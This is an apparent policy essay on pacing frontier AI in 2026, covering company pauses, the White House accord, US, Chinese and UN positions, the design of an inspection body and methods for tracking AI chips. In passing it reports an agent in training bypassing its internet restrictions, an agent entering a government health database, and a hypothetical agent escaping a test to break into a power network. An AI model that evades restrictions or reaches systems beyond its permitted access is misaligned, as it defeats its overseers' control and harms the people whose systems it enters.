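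Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit after the February revision.

OpenAI paused again in late September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the pause covered training, testing and any use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models. The company set no end date and made restarting depend on better safeguards.

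These pauses show that a company can stop for a few weeks without waiting for its rivals. But each company was responding to failures in its own systems, which it had good commercial and legal reasons to fix, rather than giving researchers or governments time to catch up. The rest of the industry also didn't stop when OpenAI did. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

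Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow, but he suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would limit misuse by customers but do little about a race in which companies use their unreleased models to build the next ones.

### What the companies ask governments to do

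The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked for preparation more than for a slowdown. The employees wanted the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development if this ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter called for "an international effort" to develop "technical and governance tools" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Amodei and two of his co-founders signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped with its wording.

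Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. They check whether it follows its stated safety practices, and they report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
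3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that they comply.

Anthropic committed to working with the evaluators and has since begun working with some. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators could supply part of the evidence an inspecting body would need, but Amodei describes their job as checking and reporting, and they would have no power to stop a training run.

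In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He asks instead for legislation with mandatory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, measures to pace frontier development, and speed limits to keep AI from taking over all the work of improving AI. The Responsible Scaling Policy similarly favours national rules, and suggests that third parties judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers and that countries harmonise their regulations.

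OpenAI has gone further towards an international institution. Its founders proposed one in 2023, and in May 2026 the company supported a US-led body that would include China. Altman and Amodei also briefed the UN Security Council on AI's risks in September. US leadership of such a body would suit an American company, but it may be the hardest part for China to accept.

Companies disagree about other rules too, in ways that tend to match their businesses. The software developer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign a July letter supporting models with openly available weights. Anthropic does not sell such models. It says it has never called for a ban on them, but it wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's outputs. Nvidia sells AI chips, so it would lose sales in a slowdown even if the slowdown applied equally to every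 developer.

### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord as a two-page document with four layers of oversight. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. An external auditor or evaluator then checks the controls again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

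The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor, and two companies could pass audits of very different strictness. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

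None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or how much compute it may use. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". These terms help explain how companies that disagree about slowing down could sign the same document. The external audits could still be useful later, because a company that has already opened its records to one outsider has less to fear from opening them to another.

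### Does competition law stop companies from slowing down together?

Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A typical example is an agreement between rivals to produce less or release a product later.

Safety concerns may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended a rule that barred engineers from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and engineers could not decide otherwise for themselves. Two AI developers that privately agreed to hold back their next models for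 six months would have a similar problem.

Other kinds of cooperation carry less legal risk. Companies can usually write technical standards together, as the accord expects them to, and they can jointly ask the government for a law. Each can also pause on its own and hope that the others follow. Competition law is an obstacle to a private agreement on speed, but not to embedded evaluators or a slowdown ordered by a government. Congress could pass an exemption, but it would protect companies only from American law, so a worldwide agreement between companies would need similar permission elsewhere.

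### Do companies want to bind themselves or their competitors?

AI companies with different motives for wanting rules could make nearly identical public statements. A company that sincerely fears the risks, and also fears falling behind, should want a rule that applies to its rivals as well, while one that mainly wants to protect its position should want rules that newcomers find expensive.

There are good reasons to suspect self-interest. Large companies can pay for audits and evaluators more easily than small ones. A speed limit would help today's leaders stay ahead, and Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to restrict China's access to chips and stop unauthorised distillation, both of which would hold back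 Anthropic's competitors. Alberto lists marketing ahead of a share sale among the common readings of the September essay, though he chooses to take Amodei's worries at face value. Quartz read an earlier essay of Amodei's as partly a "positioning statement".

Some of the evidence fits this explanation less well. More than a thousand employees signed the July letter, though a slowdown could reduce the value of any shares they own. In its policy, Anthropic asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, and OpenAI's founders wanted to exempt models below a threshold. According to thezvi, Amodei also opposes a broad federal override of state AI laws, which a company that wanted light and uniform rules would probably welcome. Evaluators with an employee's access could also embarrass the company that lets them in.

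A company's lobbying is a better test of what it wants than its essays are, but official records show only part of that lobbying. Companies that lobby the US federal government must report what they spend and which bills they discuss, but not which side they took. A large sum could therefore mean that a company was promoting a safety bill or weakening it. The positions a company takes on particular clauses are more informative, especially on clauses that would burden it. Williams and Freund think that if, as Anthropic reasons, only regulation can solve the collective action problem, the company should be campaigning harder for strong regulation than it does.

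Sincere concern and self-interest probably both play a part, and either motive would make a company support inspection of its competitors. The two would conflict over a rule that let competitors catch up, or one that let an outside inspector stop the company's own most valuable training run. Neither the embedded evaluators nor the auditors in the White House accord have that power.

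## What do the United States, China and other governments want?

Only governments could give an outside inspector the power to stop a training run, and in 2026 they talked about AI more than ever. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's September debate mentioned AI, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. But governments want different things. The United States rejects global governance of AI altogether. China supports a central role for the UN and has founded its own organisation. Twenty governments and the European Commission want to explore an institution that could check what developers do. Many developing countries care most about access to the technology.

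### The United States: national laws and an American lead

The United States and China both set out their positions at a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026. France called the meeting as Council president. It was the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for threats to international peace because it gives more people access to expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry that can be used to cause harm.

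Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" (News, *'US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'*, 2026). He saw no reason to pause development or create new global structures. He said American legislators would make rules for Americans, and other countries should do the same for their own people.

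This was already settled policy. Kratsios had used nearly the same words at the AI summit in New Delhi in February (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). When the General Assembly voted on the UN's scientific panel that month, the American delegate said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", and warned that authoritarian governments might influence them (AP, 2026).

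President Trump repeated the position at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", he said, adding that his government would not allow anything that might "control or stifle" the technology (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He also called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that need careful management. So he accepts that AI has risks but thinks they are small compared with the benefits and that the United States can handle them itself.

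American officials also want to stay ahead. In his September speech to the General Assembly, Trump said that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and that whoever wins in superintelligence, his preferred name for AI, wins overall. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he dismissed warnings that AI could kill everyone. A leader who values winning this much and sees so little danger is in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whether or not the other side races.

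The administration would rather spread its standards by selling American technology than by negotiating. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from CSIS, a research institute in Washington, describes a plan to export American chips, models and software together so that American practices become the global norm. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government complained that international bodies tend to promote "burdensome regulations" and are increasingly open to Chinese influence. A country that buys the whole package would follow rules that Washington and American companies wrote, without a treaty.

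The American position on military AI has hardened too. In 2024 the United States voted for a UN resolution on the subject, but it later voted against a similar one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The American delegation said the later resolution might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

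Leaving regulation to national governments is reasonable in some ways. Voters can remove a legislature that regulates badly, and one country can change its laws faster than 193 countries can amend a treaty. But advanced AI systems act across borders. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia can punish the company or block its products, but it can't send an inspector to the American data centre where OpenAI trains its next agent.

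### China: a role for the UN and an organisation in Shanghai

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Council that "certain major Powers" were trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly. He called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and said it should not become a game for rich countries. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he also wanted large technology companies to accept legal regulation and public oversight, and that he asked countries to promote open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt.

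China's main practical step has been to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founding agreement describes WAICO as an independent organisation of governments that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but WAICO is not part of the UN. Its aims are to promote international cooperation, keep AI development "beneficial, safe and equitable" and spread the benefits, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry presents it as a response to the wishes of the Global South, roughly the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

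Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement at the ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. By 10 November, EconoTimes was reporting 38 founding members. Nine more countries probably joined after the ceremony and still counted as founders, although neither report explains the difference.

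WAICO has no inspectors, and its published aims don't include checking what members build. Countries can therefore join without opening their data centres to inspection, which may help to explain why so many signed within months.

China has good reasons of its own to favour this kind of governance. It has far less computing power than the United States, so wider access and shared technology would weaken the main American advantage. An organisation based in Shanghai could also help spread Chinese standards among its members, much as American exports are meant to spread American ones. Chinese leaders may still be sincere about safety. At Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping asked for coordination with the United States on AI security risks and said the technology must stay under human control. China's willingness to let foreign inspectors into its data centres would be a better test of that sincerity,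 but WAICO does not ask this of any member.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The governments closest to wanting an inspecting body are those behind the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, dated 21 September. The signatories want companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents and to make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution", which should be:

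> able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed

This request is weaker than it may seem. A call to "explore" commits nobody to creating anything. "Enable verification" could mean employing inspectors, or publishing methods for national agencies to use on their own countries' companies. If a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the institution would only call a meeting, whereas OpenAI's founders proposed in 2023 that an international authority be able to restrict how such a model is deployed.

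The 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission, whose president signed. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eleven of the countries are European, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates. Other leaders can still add their names.

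None of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) was on the list in September. France's absence is surprising, since it chaired the Council's debate on frontier AI two days later. India, Japan and Brazil are also missing.

Without the United States and China, these countries could inspect at most about a tenth of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. They have some influence over the rest. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and the European Union can set conditions for selling AI to its roughly 450 million people. But using either to apply pressure would risk a dispute with the United States, and none of the signatories has proposed it.

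### Countries that want access first

A country with few AI chips and few AI researchers was not going to carry out the largest training runs anyway, so a limit on them would not change its plans. It has more to gain from a rule that brings it computing power, models in its own languages or training for its engineers. The UN says the August 2025 resolution that set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue was also meant to help "bridge digital divides".

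In November 2026 Russia used this demand to win support for its own resolution. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik, the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and companies, calls for broader access for developing nations and does not cover military uses. It also affirms the UN's central role in discussions of AI. *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), from the Russian news site 72news.ru, reports that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it and that Brazil, India and China voted for it.

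The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) cites the UN's press release for 47 abstentions, while Sputnik and the newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* give 42. The higher figure is probably right, because it comes from the UN and brings the total to 183 countries, the same as in the committee's vote on sand and dust storms. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

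The vote doesn't show that 57 countries oppose access for poorer ones. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before countries had discussed it properly. The United States thought the text favoured particular technologies. Russia's deputy ambassador called such arguments pretexts for delay.

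Support for the draft also varied. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a real part in making AI and setting its rules. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for the poorest countries to take part in the second Dialogue.

The vote also divided governments whose joint support an inspecting body would need. Norway, whose prime minister is listed first on the Call for Control, voted against the draft. Many of the countries that voted for it could give a new institution enough members, but they may see little point in one that mainly polices American and Chinese companies. Russia's interest in restraint is doubtful, since its UN ambassador has said he sees no reason for further limits on military AI.

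### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China could agree on limits without other countries, and they would probably need to agree before a wider treaty could work. After earlier talks in Beijing, Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation describes the result as a narrow deal on AI incidents.

The United States and China described their planned AI dialogue differently. On 25 September the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day confirmed a dialogue but called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". By the American account, both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term.

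The disagreement over a name could affect what the dialogue covers. If Chinese negotiators took "superintelligence" in its usual sense, they might expect to discuss the most dangerous future systems, while American negotiators, following Trump's usage, might expect to discuss AI products of any kind.

An incident channel would be useful if an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials could see the intrusion and perhaps trace it to the United States, but they couldn't tell whether it was an accident or an attack. If the American government called within an hour, explained what had happened and passed on details that helped to shut the agent down, China would have less reason to retaliate. The call would require no inspection and would reveal little about how the company trains its models.

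However, a government could make the same call after a deliberate attack. The Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe it, and they would have more reason to if earlier calls had turned out to be true. A channel can therefore build some trust over time, but it can't show whether either country is secretly training a more powerful model.

Agreements on military use have a similar limit. In November 2024 Xi and then-President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side gave up almost nothing by saying this, because neither wants a computer to start a nuclear war by mistake. But an outsider would find it very hard to check how much an officer relies on software when making such a decision.

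Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi asked for safety coordination between the two countries, while Trump spoke against global regulation. These positions may be compatible, since a deal between two governments does not need a global regulator. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) lists attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons and agents that escape control as shared dangers the two could discuss, and military use and mass surveillance as possible points of friction.

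Export controls on AI chips are probably a bigger obstacle. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has both loosened and tightened the rules since. It announced new controls only days before the Shenzhen meeting. American officials see the controls as a way to protect the country's lead and keep the best chips away from the Chinese military. China sees the same government that talks about shared risks trying to hold it back, which makes it easier to suspect that a safety agreement would have the same purpose. Fu's complaint at the Security Council about monopoly fits this view.

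In principle, the controls could also help the two countries reach an agreement. If the United States offered to sell China more chips in return for inspections of where they go and what they are used for, both sides would get something they want. American critics would object that China could use the chips to catch up and then expel the inspectors. China might also refuse to depend on a supplier that can stop sales at any time, especially if its own chip industry is improving. The offer would appeal to Washington only if it valued inspections more than the lead the controls protect, and Trump's speeches suggest it does not.

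### Why one mandate can't serve every aim

| Governments | What they put first | Where they want rules made | Position on an inspecting body |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Its technological lead and its sovereignty | National legislatures, with some bilateral talks | Opposed |
| China | Wider access and more influence over the rules | The UN and WAICO | Supports global governance, but WAICO has no inspectors |
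| Signatories of the Call for Control | Human control and safety | Existing bodies and perhaps a new institution | Willing to explore one that can "enable verification" |
| Supporters of the Russian draft | Access, though their motives vary | The UN | Not a demand of the draft |

Some of these aims are easy to combine. A country can protect both its sovereignty and its technological lead by refusing all international rules, as the United States does. But a body that carries out inspections would have to combine restraint with at least some of the other aims, and the details quickly become hard to work out.

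A limit on total computing power would be hard to negotiate because the two countries start from such different levels. The United States has about five times as much computing power as China in the largest known clusters. If both countries agreed to increase their computing power by no more than 20% a year, the ratio would stay at five to one, and China would have given up its chance to catch up. If they instead agreed on the same absolute ceiling, set at China's level, the United States would have to switch off four fifths of its capacity. They could compromise, for example by letting China grow faster until it reaches half the American level, but any compromise would still set the size of the American lead by treaty.

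Limiting the size of each training run would avoid part of this problem, because both countries could keep their chips and use them for other work. It would still restrain the country about to start the largest run, which at present would usually be the United States.

Access is also hard to combine with restraint because sharing AI makes it harder to control. If an international programme gave 50 developing countries a data centre each, those countries would gain a great deal. But inspectors would have 50 more sites to visit, and some of the chips might end up with a government that wanted to use them secretly. Sharing open models is cheaper and needs less hardware, but it permanently gives up control over them.

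An international body could reduce the conflict by offering older or less dangerous models, medical and farming tools, and paid time on data centres that it supervises, while holding back the most capable systems. The signatories of the Call for Control seem to want something like this, because they ask for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access". But the governments that receive the weaker systems might reasonably see this as permanent second-class status, which is close to what the supporters of the Russian draft say they oppose.

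Sovereignty is the hardest aim to bargain over. A government might give up some of it in return for knowledge about its rivals, but in 2026 the United States rejects global control on principle, which leaves little room for such a trade. A future administration could change this position, as could the current one after a serious enough accident.

At the Security Council, the scientists and company leaders mostly made requests that avoid these conflicts. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and secure channels for sharing newly found weaknesses. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could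 support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. But he also asked for systems for states to evaluate frontier models and verify what others are doing, which raises the question of who would run them.

### Who would vote, who would pay and where would it sit?

If the body used the General Assembly's system of one vote per state, developing countries would control it. The Group of 77, their main bloc at the UN, has 134 members, more than two thirds of the UN's membership. They could send inspectors to American and Chinese data centres and set the rules for what happens after an inspection. Neither the United States nor China is likely to give them that authority.

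The UN Security Council can make decisions that bind every state, but each of its permanent members has a veto. A body that answered to the Council could easily inspect a small country but would probably never penalise the United States, China or Russia. Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, so the body would have the least power over the countries it most needed to oversee.

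States could instead weight votes by what each has at stake. The International Monetary Fund gives richer members more votes, and the United States has enough to block major decisions alone. If an AI body allocated votes by computing power, the United States would have a large majority and could pass almost anything. A more balanced rule would require separate majorities from the two leading powers, other countries with large data centres, and everyone else. This would protect each group from the others but also let any group stop the body from acting.

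Even appointing experts can cause disputes. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the UN's scientific panel because it objected to a Russian member, although the panel does no inspections. Governments would care far more about the nationality of an inspector who could enter a data centre and see unreleased models.

Funding raises a similar problem of control. Under the UN's scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States owes 22% of the regular budget and China about 20%. An inspecting body funded the same way would get more than two fifths of its money from the two countries it most needed to inspect, and either could cripple it by not paying. A small fee on each large data centre might be a steadier source of money. A fee of 0.1% of the cost of a $10 billion site, for example, would raise $10 million. But governments would still have to collect the fee from their own companies and pass it on.

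Poorer countries would need money just to take part, as Zambia's abstention shows. A state that can't pay for a delegation or a few technical experts has a vote but little influence over the details. Paying for poorer countries to take part would cost little compared with running inspections and could win support from countries that otherwise expect to gain nothing from the body.

The location would matter more for this body than for most, because its offices would hold records of where countries keep their chips and how they use them. The host country's intelligence services could more easily watch the staff, enter the building or recruit an informant. American officials would be very unlikely to send such records to Shanghai, and Chinese officials would worry about sending theirs to New York. A host can also refuse entry to people it dislikes. In 1988 the United States denied a visa to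 the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the UN General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva so that he could speak.

Geneva or Vienna would be a more natural choice, since both host large UN bodies and neither Switzerland nor Austria has a frontier AI programme to protect. However, Switzerland voted against the Russian draft in November, so some of the draft's supporters might not consider it fully neutral. The two leading powers could also keep the most sensitive records out of any headquarters and let inspectors examine them only on site.

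## Can outsiders find and count the chips?

Before inspectors could check what a country does with its AI chips, they would need to know how many it has and where they are. Most inspection proposals start with chips because code, model weights and research ideas are much easier to hide. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, need a lot of electricity and cooling, and come from a few factories.

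Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the supply chain for AI chips with the one for nuclear technology. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Belfield assumes that the best AI will keep needing more compute, but this trend may not last.

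### From lithography machine to data centre

Advanced chips are made with lithography machines, which use light to print tiny patterns on discs of silicon called wafers. ASML sells few of its most advanced machines, and its engineers service them for years. Each machine therefore has a sales record, a maintenance history and usually an export licence.

The buyer is a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia, for example, designs its AI chips but orders them mainly from TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry's records show how many wafers it processed and for whom. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 facilities that make the most advanced AI chips.

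The processor also needs stacks of very fast memory, which a packaging plant mounts next to it. Inspectors can check the foundry's figures against purchases of this memory. If a chip needs eight stacks and its designer bought 8 million, there should be about a million chips.

A manufacturer such as Supermicro then builds the chips into servers, often eight to a server, and records their serial numbers and the buyer. If a server crosses a border, both countries should have a customs record. The data centre that receives it has a contract for electricity and usually a building permit.

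These records belong to many companies in several countries, and as far as Scher and Thiergart know, nobody has combined them into a central register. They are also more useful near the start of the supply chain, because a foundry can't easily hide a lithography machine, while a server that has had three owners could be hard to find. CNAS (2026), a research institute in Washington, notes that new chip factories take years to build. A country that wanted secret chips would therefore probably find it easier to divert existing ones than to build a secret factory.

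### How much space and power would a large run need?

Suppose a developer wants to carry out a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a size that American rules have used as a compute threshold. Each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, and the run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The number of chips it needs is:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000

If each chip takes 1.4 kW, including cooling and other overhead, the run needs about 45 MW.

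These inputs are reasonable for the H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Its peak speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, so the example assumes 40% of the peak, which is fairly typical. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW each. That figure would lower the example's total to 39 MW.

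Using other chips would change the run's power needs more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and uses 170 MW, or 2.1 kW for each H100-equivalent. At that rate the run would need 67 MW. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a total of just over 10 GW for the world's AI chips, or about 0.7 kW for each H100-equivalent. At that rate the run would need a little over 20 MW.

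Even the highest of these figures is small compared with the capacity of the largest data centres. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimated in September 2026 that the largest operating site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had a capacity of about 946 MW. The 45 MW run would use about a twentieth of that. Inspectors could watch the site being built and measure its electricity use exactly, but still not know whether such a run was taking place inside.

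A run ten times larger would need half the site and be harder to hide. But a developer willing to wait longer could use fewer chips. The original run would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips.

### Methods for finding chips

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Total sales and first buyers | Resale, smuggling and use | Public estimates of each country's and company's chips |
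| Chip registry | Registered chips that disappear | Chips that nobody registered | No international registry |
| Location checks | Chips outside their approved region | Chips without the feature, and who uses them | Nvidia software on over 100,000 chips |
| Satellite and thermal images | Construction, cooling equipment and heat | Small sites, and whether the computers are for AI | Estimates of the size of known sites |
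| Electricity data | Large new users of power | Small sites and private power supplies | Little public evidence of use in finding secret sites |
| Site visits | Which chips are present that day | Undeclared sites and later removals | American officials and Nvidia visit some buyers |
| Intelligence and informants | Secret sites and deliberate deception | Anything that no source knows or reports | Mostly secret |

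Scher and Thiergart think a fairly simple registry could start within a year if governments wanted one enough. Each country would declare the data centres that hold AI chips and list every chip by its identification number. Inspectors would visit and ask to see a random sample of the listed chips. If a data centre had secretly removed a tenth of its chips, inspectors who checked 30 would have a 96% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If it had removed only 1%, they would have a 26% chance, and would need to check about 300 to reach 95%. Between visits, cameras and guards at the exits could watch for removals, as some nuclear agreements have allowed.

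This would work well for declared chips and needs no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart assume worldwide political will similar to that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### Location checks and American law

A chip that reports its own location could reduce the need for visits. One way is for a server at a known place to send the chip a message and time the reply. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most about 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. A slow network can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not closer.

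The server also has to know that the right chip answered. Each chip would prove this with a secret key stored inside it, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a determined state, and expect more secure ones to take at least two years to develop. Adding a sealed security processor next to each existing chip might be quicker, taking one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Each side would still have to trust that the other had not built in a secret weakness.

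Nvidia already has a simpler system called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a program that sends information about the chips in their servers to Nvidia's cloud service. When the software came out, Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. But on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it.

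TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it also has not given a start date or explained how it will check locations during audits. The software can't switch off a chip that is found in the wrong country.

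As of early December 2026, American law does not require location checks, but it may soon. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or monitor the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. A House committee approved the bill in March, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed has agreed to include it in the final version. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

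The law might not require any change to the chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted regular on-site audits, or certificates from an American company that controls the chips, instead of an electronic check. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that electronic checks could give hackers a new way into the chips. Audits would avoid this problem, but they would need more staff and happen less often.

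Even a strict version of the law would not help an international body find most AI chips, because it would apply only to exports and most AI chips stay in the United States. The location data would also be used for American export controls, and the US government would not have to share it with other governments.

### Why not look for the data centres?

Satellites can photograph construction sites, power lines and cooling equipment without anyone's permission. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so thermal images can help show whether it is running. Epoch AI based its estimate for the Huawei site on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company statements and information about which chips were available. The estimate shows that outsiders can roughly measure a large site in China, but Huawei had not hidden this one, so it is not evidence that they could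 find a secret site.

Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret data centres might work if each had more than 50,000 AI chips. The run in the example needs 32,000, so it could escape notice even in a single building. It could also use several smaller sites. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about as much power as 5,500 American homes, and when they wrote, about 500 data centres worldwide already had a capacity of more than 10 MW. At the time, more than 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI, so most of the buildings a search found would be irrelevant.

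For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory, with the search for buildings as a backup. Inspections would also raise more objections if they covered every large data centre, because some house secret government networks and no AI chips.

Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers could reveal undeclared sites. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay people who report chip smuggling between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. But an international body would have no spies of its own, so it would depend on its members for intelligence, and they might withhold their best evidence to protect their sources.

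### What smuggling shows about the difficulty of counting

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking, and many chips seem to have got past them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's total AI compute and would be enough for 20 runs like the one in the example at the same time.

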